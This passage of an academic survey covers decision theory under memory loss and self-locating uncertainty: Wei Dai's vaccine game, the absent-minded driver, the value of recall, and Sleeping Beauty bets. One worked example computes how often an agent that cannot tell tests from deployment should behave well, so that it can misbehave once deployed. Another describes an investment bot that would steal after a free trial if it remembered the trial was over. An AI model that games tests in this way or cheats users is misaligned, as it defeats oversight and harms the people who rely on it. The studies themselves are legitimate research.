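The protection disappears if neither the earlier self nor the later one trusts the other. Bradley's purest example is a conversion that changes what someone concludes from the same evidence. Each self thinks the other is irrational, so each bets to limit the damage from the other's bet, even when she knows all about both bets. Bradley proposes that an agent is coherent over time if her selves agree about which of them is better placed to judge and the worse-placed one defers. Ordinary forgetting can meet this standard, because a person who knows she has forgotten something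 will defer to the self who knew it.

Briggs proposed a test for distinguishing incoherence from doubt about one's future self. Someone who expects to forget tonight's dinner violates Reflection, but the test allows that they may only be doubting their future self. Anna Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the test is too strict and wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

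A forgetful agent can also protect herself. *Anthropic decision theory* suggests leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment or, like Ulysses, having oneself tied to the mast. She has to do this before the memory loss, because if her memory is wiped between two wakings, she won't remember on the second any promise she made on the first.

### The vaccine game

Someone who wakes without her memories may not know which waking this is, and a copy may not know which copy it is. To restate the independence axiom for such an agent, let p be its credence that it is at one location and 1 − p its credence that it is at another. The mixture pA + (1−p)C then means getting A at the first location and C at the second.

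In an ordinary mixture, the agent gets only one of the prizes. Fishburn and Wakker report that this persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson to accept independence, after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has a right one, but a coin toss between the two never delivers both, so the value of one prize can't depend on the other. This argument doesn't apply to two locations in the same world, because they aren't mutually exclusive and both prizes are delivered.

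In the 2009 LessWrong post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai turned this into a game. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Wei Dai gives no odds, so suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work. You and your copy think alike, so you both press the same button.

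| Button | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Chance that someone is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both immune | Neither immune | 1/2 |
| B | Neither immune | Both immune | 1/2 |
| C | Only the original immune | Only the clone immune | 1 |

You should obviously press C. But if an outcome says only which vaccine *I* get, C is an even mixture of A and B, since I am equally likely to be the original or the clone. A and B are equally good by symmetry, so independence implies

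½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B = B,

and C is no better than either. The parent who would rather toss a coin for the car than give it to one of her children breaks the axiom in the same way.

All three buttons give each copy a 1/2 chance of immunity and produce one immune copy on average. C is better only because it ensures that at least one copy becomes immune. An agent that cared only about the average number of immune copies would be indifferent between the buttons and wouldn't violate independence.

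Wei Dai's own derivation fixes what happens at one location and varies the other. Independence implies

pA + (1−p)A ≻ pB + (1−p)A if and only if pA + (1−p)B ≻ pB + (1−p)B.

The first term on each side of a preference is what the original gets, and the second is what the clone gets. The right-hand preference is true because if the clone gets B, you want the original to get A. The left-hand preference is false because if the clone gets A, you want the original to get B.

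Fishburn and Wakker describe *conjoint independence*, a condition on the parts of a single outcome. It requires that if two alternatives share a part, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that part is. Once both copies really exist, the formula above is a condition of this kind, with each copy's vaccine as one part. It is a poor requirement for rational preferences in general, since anyone who wants a matching pair of shoes violates it by choosing the left shoe based on the right one.

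### Why the location probability has no work to do

Wei Dai concluded that neither way of describing the consequences works. If they are local, "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. If they are global, pressing C has the consequence "the original gets A and the clone gets B" at both locations. The utility is then 1 at each, and the average is

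p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

whether you think you are probably the original or probably the clone. Nor can we put global consequences into the mixture pA + (1−p)C, because it would then describe two different complete histories of the same world.

One commenter thought it was enough to treat being the original and being the clone as different states of the world. As the average shows, this is harmless if the consequences are global, but it gives the location probability no role. Another commenter restated the game with two people in numbered rooms who each win $100 if they press different numbers. Both have a button marked "my room number", so the solution is easy. Wei Dai replied that it was easy because game theory takes the interaction between players into account, and that the probability of being in either room never enters the calculation.

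The copies in the vaccine game affect each other only through your preferences. Wei Dai also had physical interaction in mind, and another commenter supplied an example. Button X pays $100 with probability p each time you press it. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only until it has paid once. You enter the room twice, and someone erases your memory in between, so you press the same button both times. The expected totals are

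X: 2p × $100 and Y: (2p − p²) × $150.

Y is better if p is below 2/3, and X is better if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, X averages $180 and Y averages $148.50.

This doesn't break independence, even though $150 is better than $100, because X and Y only appear to pay with equal probability. If you always press Y, there is a p/2 chance that this is the second visit and the prize has already gone, so each press pays with probability p(1 − p/2). At p = 0.9 that is 0.495, which makes a press of Y worth $74.25, compared with $90 for X. Calculating the correct probabilities therefore requires knowing what you do on the other visit.

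### Describing what both copies get

The argument against pressing C depends on an outcome that omits the other copy's vaccine, which you care about. "An even chance that I get A or B" fits at least three arrangements. If both copies follow one coin toss, someone is immune with probability 1/2. If each copy tosses its own coin, they get different vaccines half the time, and the probability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. With button C, the probability is 1. If the outcome lists both vaccines, it distinguishes the three arrangements, and C is no longer a mixture of the other two buttons.

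A reader made a similar point under Wei Dai's post in 2024, and Wei Dai largely accepted it, at least for *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Pressing C is strong evidence that the other copy presses C too. Wei Dai had originally assumed *causal decision theory*, which judges an act only by what it causes. Wei Dai suggested that, under causal decision theory, pressing C just causes an even chance of receiving either vaccine, and that this part of the post was therefore more of an argument against that theory than against independence.

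The reader doubted even that, and a calculation supports the doubt. Suppose you treat the other copy's choice as fixed but unknown, and think it presses C with probability c and otherwise A or B with equal probability. If you press A or B, the two of you get different vaccines half the time, and the chance that someone is immune is 3/4. If you press C, the vaccines differ with probability ½ + c/2, and the chance is 3/4 + c/4. With c = 0.2, C gives 0.80 compared with 0.75. A causal decision theorist who lists both vaccines therefore also prefers C, unless c is 0, so the trouble came from the local description rather than the causal theory.

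### Ranking plans

This calculation still needed a guess about what the other copy would do. Vladimir Nesov, in reply to Wei Dai, proposed evaluating whole strategies instead of single actions. An agent that can't tell two situations apart must act the same way in both, which limits the strategies available to it. In the vaccine game, the strategies "press A", "press B" and "press C" are ordinary lotteries over full outcomes. The only probabilities left concern which vaccine works, and the expected utilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

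Nesov explained what we lose by valuing each location separately. Two copies with three buttons each have nine possible pairs of actions, and an agent can prefer these pairs in any order. If it instead gives each copy's three actions separate values and adds them up, it has only six numbers to work with. No such numbers fit the vaccine game. Let f be the value of the original's vaccine and g the value of the clone's. Preferring A for the original when the clone gets B requires

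f(A) + g(B) > f(B) + g(B),

so f(A) > f(B). Preferring B for the original when the clone gets A requires f(B) > f(A).

Nesov went further and called independence only an approximation even for ordinary uncertainty, because what you would do if a coin landed one way can affect what happens if it lands the other. Imagine someone who tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if you lose. If you win, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid. A plan to pay is worth

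½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

before the toss. A commenter replied that once you have lost, the game is over and you should keep your $100. Whoever is right about that, a preference for the plan before the toss doesn't break independence, because the plan is a lottery with two known prizes.

### Probabilities that the axioms were not meant for

One can also defend independence by denying that it ever applied to location probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, and that the mathematics doesn't require us to read probabilities as degrees of belief. But that doesn't mean the theorem applies to every set of numbers that adds up to 1.

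According to Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, these numbers are unusual because the uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, meaning that all the possibilities belong to the same world, as they do for the two copies. No physical process puts "you" into one copy or the other, so there is no objective chance for your credence to match. If you wake without a clock and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only *superficially* self-locating. You woke once, and each possible time belongs to a different possible world, so facts about how long people sleep can guide your credence.

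Adlam argues that in bets, pure self-locating credences only reflect how much the agent cares about each copy. In one example, five copies of you are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each must bet on which number it has before it can judge its size. If you care equally about every copy, all five should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If you care about copies in proportion to their mass, and their mass is now proportional to their numbers, the copy with 10 gets 10/18 of the total weight, so all five should bet on 10. Adlam thinks rationality permits any non-negative weights.

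No choice of weights can represent the aim in the vaccine game, which is that at least one copy be safe. If the original's immunity counts for w and the clone's for 1 − w, button A is worth ½ × 1 = ½, and button C is worth ½w + ½(1 − w) = ½. The buttons still tie for every w because weights can only change how much each copy matters.

Denying that the axioms cover location probabilities therefore removes the apparent counterexample but leaves open which button the agent should press. Listing both vaccines keeps the theorem, provided the agent also has a view about what the other copy will do. Ranking plans also keeps the theorem, and the agent needs no separate view about the other copy because a plan already specifies what every copy does. This approach requires only that the agent's preferences be about whole outcomes. Wei Dai later built a decision theory that made no reference to "me"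 or "here", and was satisfied with it until realizing that people plausibly have values that do refer to these, and that such values may not be straightforward to translate into preferences over whole outcomes.

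## Choosing a plan when memory will be lost: the absent-minded driver

To rank plans, an agent needs to know where it may have to act and which of those situations it won't be able to tell apart. Game theorists show both in a *decision tree*, which branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. Every path stops at an *end point*. An *information set* is a group of choice points that the agent can't tell apart when it reaches them, so a plan has to prescribe the same thing at each.

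An agent has *perfect recall* if any two points in the same information set follow the same sequence of earlier information sets and choices. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*, like someone who hides a spare key and later forgets which drawer it is in. In the extreme case, one path runs through the same information set twice, so the agent can't tell whether it has already been there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, named this *absentmindedness*. It needn't involve memory loss. A driver may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. The agent may also be an organisation that must give the same simple instructions to staff in different places.

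Piccione and Rubinstein attach utilities to the end points and assume that preferences over lotteries on end points satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Information sets group only the points where the agent chooses, so two end points can have different utilities even if the agent will never know which one it reached, as with Nora's own goldfish and the lookalike.

### The best plan

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), and the second leads home (utility 4). If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel (utility 1). He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

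If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. No fixed rule takes him home, but he can do so some of the time by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin at each junction would give 1.25.

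Randomising helps the driver only if he does it afresh at each junction. If he tosses one coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, which is less than the 1 he would get by always continuing. Randomising at each junction wouldn't help either if he could remember which junctions he had passed. The value of his plan would then be linear in each probability, so he could always do at least as well by setting each one to 0 or 1. The absent-minded driver's formula is not linear because he uses the same p at both junctions, which produces a p² term.

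All of this depends on the driver caring where he ends up. Suppose his utility depends only on what he perceives, and he will fall asleep at the end of the drive and never be able to tell the three destinations apart. All three then have the same utility, so he is indifferent among all plans. If he could recognise the disastrous area but would mistake the motel for home, the motel and home would each have utility 4, and a plan to continue with probability p at each intersection would have expected utility 4p. He should then always continue, which would always take him to the motel.

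### Changing the plan at a junction

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and has decided to continue. He will pass both junctions, so when he reaches one, he gives credence ½ to being at each. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his tastes haven't changed. But if he switches to a plan of exiting, he can only be at the first junction, where exiting gives 0 and he should continue.

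Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so his credence that a given junction is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders the whole plan. If he is at the first junction, a new p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The average is

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

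which is highest at p = 1/3. By this reckoning the change raises his expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who used p = 1/3 at every junction would average only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 he started with.

The driver would then keep revising the plan. A driver who follows p = 1/3 should have credence 3/4 in being at the first junction, and reconsidering with that credence gives p = 1/2, then 5/12. In general, a driver who follows p would revise it to 2/3 − p/2. The sequence converges to p = 4/9, the only plan that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver would never want to change. Its average payoff is about 1.19 per trip.

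### Changing only the present act

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that there is no paradox. They accepted that the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those on the road, but denied that the two conflict. A driver at one junction can decide only what to do there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed and ask whether to exit now.

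With credence 3/5 in the first junction, exiting is worth

(3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first junction, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and pass it with probability 2/3, which is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

(3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that every best plan passes such a check. They didn't think this settled the matter, and in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they note that Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over the other junction as a "mysterious psychic process". They ask what equally mysterious process persuades a driver that his change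 of mind is a one-off, when he will soon face identical circumstances.

That question is fair, but it also counts against replanning. The replanning driver assumes that if this is the first junction, he will use his new p at the second. But in setting his credence at 3/5, he assumes that if this is the second junction, he used the old p at the first. The junctions look the same to him and he remembers nothing, so an argument that persuades him at one should persuade him at the other. He changes p either only at this junction, which gives the tie above, or at both.

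If it happens at both, his credence in the first junction has to change with p, to 1/(1 + p). A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *the absent minded driver* worked out the resulting average as

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at about p = 0.53. The same commenter explained why this is the wrong thing to maximise. Any trip that pays something passes both junctions, so the formula counts its payoff twice, although the driver receives it once. It gives the average payoff per junction, which he can raise by exiting early and so seeing fewer junctions. If we count each trip once, we are back to 4p − 3p² and p = 2/3.

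| What the driver changes | p he settles on | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The plan from here on, with credences from the old plan | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| The plan at both junctions, averaged over junctions | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| The plan at both junctions, averaged over trips | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| The present act only | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply contains a harder test. A program computes the driver's strategy at each junction. He can then type Y to follow it, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some fixed probability from then on, without prompting him again. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. A driver who expects always to type Y will calculate, as before, that typing N now is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6. In this case, the change really would affect later junctions but not earlier ones.

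The calculation is correct, but the keyboard has changed the problem. If he types N with probability q whenever the program asks, his trip is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (2/3) × [3q + 2(1 − q)] = 4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3.

His expected payoff is highest at q = 1/4, where it is 1.375, so even in the bar he should plan to type N a quarter of the time. He can beat 4/3 because the replacement program works as a memory. Once it is running, the car behaves differently at the second junction from how it would have behaved at the first. The original problem excluded any external device for keeping track, so the test gives no reason to abandon p = 2/3 on a road without the keyboard. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule".

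### Where checking single acts goes wrong

Checking single acts gives a driver no reason to abandon a good plan, but it can't be relied on to find one. If the first exit is instead worth 2, the second 0 and the motel 3, a plan of continuing with probability p at each junction is worth 2 − 2p + 3p². Always continuing is best and gives 3. But always exiting, which gives 2, also passes the check, because a driver who continued just once would exit at the second junction and get 0. Even p = 1/3 passes, because exiting and continuing are then both worth 3/2 at a junction, although it is the worst plan and averages 5/3.

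Wei Dai's post makes this criticism in general terms, and adds that the check can also reject every plan. In the original problem without randomising, a driver who always continues would rather exit once, and one who always exits would rather continue once. Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. Treating the two junctions as separate people leads to a similar problem. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. In one solution of that game, both exit with probability 1/3. In another, one agent always exits and the other always continues. This gives an average payoff of 2, more than any plan can give a single driver who can't tell which agent he is.

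The check also needs the right credences. Piccione and Rubinstein consider another reasonable rule, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. Under the best plan, that rule gives the driver credence 2/3 that he is at the first junction. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the best plan fails the check.

That rule suits a different kind of reasoning. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of choosing at a junction. A causal decision theorist considers changing only his present act and uses credences like the driver's 3/5, which reflect how often each junction is reached. An evidential decision theorist treats his present choice as evidence of what he does at every junction he can't tell from this one, and uses credences that leave the probability of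 each trip as it was in the bar. The driver then maximises 4p − 3p² again.

A result that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2024 shows how these relate to the best plan. As Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, restate it, every best plan passes the evidential check, and every plan that passes the evidential check also passes the causal one. The converses can fail, but there are two useful special cases:

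- If the agent has only one information set, as the driver does, only best plans pass the evidential check.
- If the agent is never absentminded, the evidential and causal checks pass the same plans.

When there are several information sets, a bad plan can pass even the evidential check. Suppose someone hides a key in the left or right drawer, forgets which, and later opens one drawer. Finding the key is worth 3 in the right drawer, which is safer, and 1 in the left. Not finding it is worth 0. The plan "hide it left, look left" is worth 1, and changing only the hiding place or only the search gives 0, so neither change looks worthwhile. The plan "hide it right, look right" is worth 3, but reaching it requires changing both choices together, which the person can do by planning in advance.

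### Problems too large for pen and paper

Larger problems have the same mathematical form. According to Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, the expected utility of a plan is always a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the plan. If a path passes through one information set k times, the polynomial can contain a probability raised to the power k. On a road with three junctions, where the third exit is worth 10, driving past all of them is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the value is

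10p²(1 − p) + p³ = 10p² − 9p³.

The best p is 20/27, which gives about 1.83. Conversely, maximising any polynomial over probabilities of this kind is equivalent to finding the best plan for some forgetful agent. Finding the best plan is therefore *NP-hard* in general, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Plans that pass the causal check are easier to find. They are the polynomial's *first-order optima*, where no small change in the probabilities gives an improvement in proportion to its size. If the driver continues with probability c and exits with probability e, the plan is worth 4ce + c². The slope is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e, and both slopes are 8/3 at c = 2/3 and e = 1/3. He meets 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 junctions per trip on average, and dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives the 8/5 he calculated for each act on the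 road.

First-order optima can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. One of Tewolde and colleagues' simplest examples has an agent whose designers test it in simulation before deployment. The agent can't tell a test from the real thing. There is a 4/5 chance of a first test and, if it passes, a 4/5 chance of a second. If it misbehaves in a test, it gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, its plan is worth

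(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25)(10 − 9g).

Always misbehaving passes the check, because it is worth 2 and behaving well once would lower this to 1.8. But the best plan is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which gives an expected utility of about 2.43.

Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 test problems, some with millions of points in their trees. The problems covered simulated testing, searches in which the agent must forget private information about unsuitable candidates, and random trees. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan when it finishes, reached an answer in 28 per cent of the problems. The other methods looked only for first-order optima. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction of steepest improvement, succeeded in 72 per cent. A form of *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better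 so far, succeeded in 90 per cent. Regret matching was often faster by orders of magnitude and usually found plans at least as good.

### The value of recall

If the driver could remember whether he had passed a junction, he would continue at the first, exit at the second and get 4. Without that memory, his best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3. Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as the ratio of what an agent gets with perfect recall to what it gets without, which here is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

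They also prove, without solving for the best plan, that this ratio can't exceed 4. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first junction and exit at the second. If he flips a fair coin at each junction, he does this with probability 1/4, so his expected utility is at least a quarter of the utility of home. The ratio would be exactly 4 if the motel were worth nothing.

The ratio depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Adding 10 to all three of the driver's utilities lowers it from 3 to 14 ÷ (34/3), or about 1.24, but leaves the difference at 4 − 4/3 = 8/3. This difference is the most utility he should be willing to give up for a reliable note on the dashboard.

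Recall can be valuable to an agent acting alone only if the problem involves absentmindedness or chance. Suppose someone sees a randomly drawn number from 1 to 10 and must name it immediately and again later. She gets 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. She always succeeds if she remembers the number, but only one time in ten if she forgets it after the first answer. If a problem involves neither absentmindedness nor chance, the best plan does equally well with or without recall. The owner of the key, for example, needs to remember only the plan to know which drawer it is in.

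### Forgetting on purpose

An agent acting alone can't do worse under its best plan by gaining recall, because it can ignore what it remembers. But recall can leave an agent worse off when other people respond to the fact that it remembers. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that offers a customer a free trial and then handles her money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly, because an attempt to steal would carry a large risk of being caught during the trial, and so she can trust it. If it remembers, it will be honest during the trial and steal afterwards. She foresees this and leaves, and both end up worse off.

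Forgetting can also strengthen a negotiator's position. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt 2026) describes a negotiation in which one party makes repeated offers until a deadline and the other accepts or rejects them. A respondent who knows this is the last round will take a poor offer, because the alternative is nothing. A respondent who can't tell which round it is may reasonably refuse, hoping for a better offer later. The proposer may then concede to save the deal. This outcome isn't guaranteed. In another equilibrium the respondent accepts the poor offer immediately, and in a third the parties delay and sometimes fail to agree.

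Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask when someone should choose to forget. They imagine a pill that erases selected memories but leaves the person aware of having taken it. They assume the pill doesn't change the utility of any end point, so it can be worth taking only because it changes what people do.

In one of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at v on both days. The shopkeeper has plenty of stock and knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

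Suppose first that the shopkeeper remembers, and charges a price *a* on the first day. The customer knows that buying will reveal a high *v* and raise tomorrow's price. Let *t* be the value of *v* at which he is indifferent between buying and waiting.

1. If he buys, the shopkeeper learns that v is at least t and charges t the next day, provided t is at least 1/2.
2. If he waits, the shopkeeper learns that v is below t and charges t/2, which is the best price for someone whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to t.
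3. At v = t, buying today gains him t − a and nothing tomorrow, while waiting gains him t − t/2. These are equal when t = 2a.

Customers with v above 2a therefore pay a and then 2a. Those between a and 2a pay a on the second day only. Expected revenue is

(1 − 2a) × 3a + a × a = 3a − 5a²,

which is highest at a = 0.3, where it equals 0.45. A customer who values the item at 0.5 refuses to pay 0.3 on the first day, although he would gain from the purchase, because he is protecting tomorrow's price.

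Suppose the shopkeeper takes the pill each night, and the customer knows it. The shopkeeper won't remember a purchase, so the customer buys whenever v is at least the price. The best price is 0.5 on both days, and expected revenue is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Forgetting raises expected revenue by 0.05, as would a binding promise to keep the price at 0.5.

The customer has to be sure that the forgetting is real. If the shopkeeper only pretended to take the pill, he could charge 0.5 again to anyone who had bought and 0.25 to anyone who hadn't. That would bring in an extra 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, but a customer who suspected it would go back to hiding his value. For software, Schlegel and Sun suggest secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running and confirm that it deletes the information it has collected.

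The shopkeeper's gain also assumes that he doesn't mind forgetting in itself. If he measures utility by revenue but dislikes losing a day's memories, his end points with the pill are no longer as good as those without it. He should then take the pill only if the memory loss lowers his utility by less than 0.05 over the two days.

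## Setting the price of a bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem

The absent-minded driver collects one payoff per trip, however many junctions he passes. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the forgetful agent can collect a payoff each time she acts, and what she should bet depends on how she adds up those payoffs.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing what the experimenters will do. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike and nobody tells her the day. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? The philosopher Adam Elga answered 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis replied a year later that it should be 1/2. Those who agree with Elga are called *thirders*, and those who agree with Lewis are called *halfers*.

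Elga's argument starts from what Beauty should think if she learned that it was Monday. The experimenters could leave the toss until Monday night without changing anything, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. If the coin landed tails, she also has no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday. Let h be her credence in heads when she first wakes. The remaining 1 − h divides equally between the two tails wakings, so on learning that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes

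h / (h + (1 − h)/2).

This equals 1/2 only if h = 1/3.

Lewis argues that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking tells her nothing about the coin and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. The formula then gives 2/3 for heads once she learns that it is Monday, which many people find hard to believe about a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. *Double halfers* avoid that result by keeping 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday, but they have to give up the usual rule for learning what day it is. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority among published positions.

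### The price of a coupon

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) replaces the question about credence with one about money. Each time Beauty wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is linear in money. She can't tell the wakings apart, so if she buys at one, she buys at both.

Suppose first that every purchase counts, for example because she gives all her winnings to a cause she cares about. The plan to buy loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails, so on Sunday it is worth

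½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3. Now suppose that she counts the run once, by taking the average over the wakings in it. Tails is then worth only 1 − x, and the plan is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so she should buy only below 1/2. At a price of 60p, the first Beauty expects to gain 10p and the second to lose 10p.

Both calculations use Beauty's Sunday credence in tails, 1/2, which halfers and thirders both accept. Neither uses her credence on waking. The coupons and payments are also the same. The prices differ only because the first Beauty thinks two gains of 40p are twice as good as one, while the second thinks a run in which she gains 40p at each waking is worth 40p.

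Averaging is an odd way to treat money that ends up in one bank account. It makes more sense for someone who thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as separate people and cares how well off people are on average. But then she must also decide which people to include. If she averages over her waking selves and n others, whom the coupon doesn't affect, she breaks even when

2(1 − x)/(2 + n) = x/(1 + n), or x = (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n).

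Her price is 1/2 if nobody else exists, about 0.57 with one other person, and close to 2/3 in a large population. Armstrong compares this to a known difficulty for halfers, whose credences can depend on which observers they regard as being in their situation.

Beauty can set her price on Sunday because her waking selves will remember what she decided then. In some versions there is no Sunday, and a machine creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails. Armstrong argues that the origin of a decision problem should make no difference. If Beauty had also forgotten everything before Monday, but still knew the rules and what she wanted, she shouldn't pay to get those memories back before choosing, because they wouldn't help her decide. The newly created people should therefore buy at the same prices as she does.

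*Anthropic decision theory* extends this to agents who aren't identical. Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For Beauty's two selves, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming, but "We will decide in opposite ways" isn't, because both selves would reason from it to the same act. An agent following the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to heads and tails. Armstrong claims only that following the theory secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. When the agents differ, the theory also needs an agreed way of dividing those gains, which Armstrong leaves open.

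### A payoff that Beauty forgets

Memory loss doesn't affect money, because Beauty can see both purchases on her bank statement. Suppose instead that buying the coupon causes her x units of discomfort and gives her 1 unit of pleasure if the coin landed tails, and that both feelings end before she goes back to sleep.

If Beauty has whole-experience utility and adds her experiences up, she should still buy the bet at any price below 2/3, because tails brings two net gains of 1 − x and she counts both even though she will forget at least one. If she has final-memory utility and counts only the pleasure and discomfort she will remember, the price depends on when the experimenters give her the drug. Ackermans points out that published versions of the story differ on this.

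| Wakings that Beauty forgets | Whole-experience price | Final-memory price |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, but only if tails (Armstrong, Schwarz) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday, however the coin lands (Lewis) | 2/3 | 1 |
| Every waking (Elga) | 2/3 | Indifferent at any price |

In the first version, she will remember the discomfort if the coin lands heads, and only Tuesday's experiences if it lands tails. The plan is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), as it was for the Beauty who counted the run once. In Lewis's version, she also forgets the discomfort after heads. The only result of buying that she can then remember is Tuesday's gain, so the plan is worth ½(1 − x), and she should accept any price below 1. In Elga's version, she remembers none of these experiences and has no reason to buy or decline.

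### Staking a share of wealth

A bettor may also have to decide how much to stake. In 1956 the engineer John Kelly showed that, over repeated favourable bets, a bettor's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they stake the share of it that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth.

Suppose someone offers Beauty an even-money bet on tails at each waking, and she stakes a share f of whatever she then has. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − f, and tails multiplies it by (1 + f)². The expected logarithm of her growth is

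½ ln(1 − f) + ½ × 2 ln(1 + f),

which is highest at f = 1/3. One run then leaves her with either 2/3 or 16/9 of her starting wealth, and over many runs her wealth grows by about 9 per cent per run. If she staked everything, she would have a higher expected wealth after one run, but the first heads would ruin her.

A third is also what Kelly's rule recommends for a single even-money bet on an event with probability 2/3. A thirder who considers only the present bet maximises

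(2/3) ln(1 + f) + (1/3) ln(1 − f)

and gets f = 1/3, just as she did on Sunday. It is tempting to conclude that growth favours the thirder's credence. But the Sunday calculation again used a probability of 1/2. The 2 in front of ln(1 + f) is there because the logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of initial wealth plus a separate term for each bet, and tails brings two bets. Maximising growth is therefore a case of counting every bet, with logarithms in place of pounds. If Beauty averaged those terms over the wakings in a run, she would maximise ½ ln(1 − f) + ½ ln(1 + f) and stake nothing.

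The terms add up in this way only if Beauty's Tuesday stake is a share of wealth that includes her Monday winnings. If the experimenters hold all the money until Wednesday and each stake is a share of her Sunday wealth, tails multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f. She then maximises ½ ln(1 − f) + ½ ln(1 + 2f), which gives f = 1/4. The second win adds less utility than the first because it adds the same amount of money to a larger total.

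### What a price can reveal

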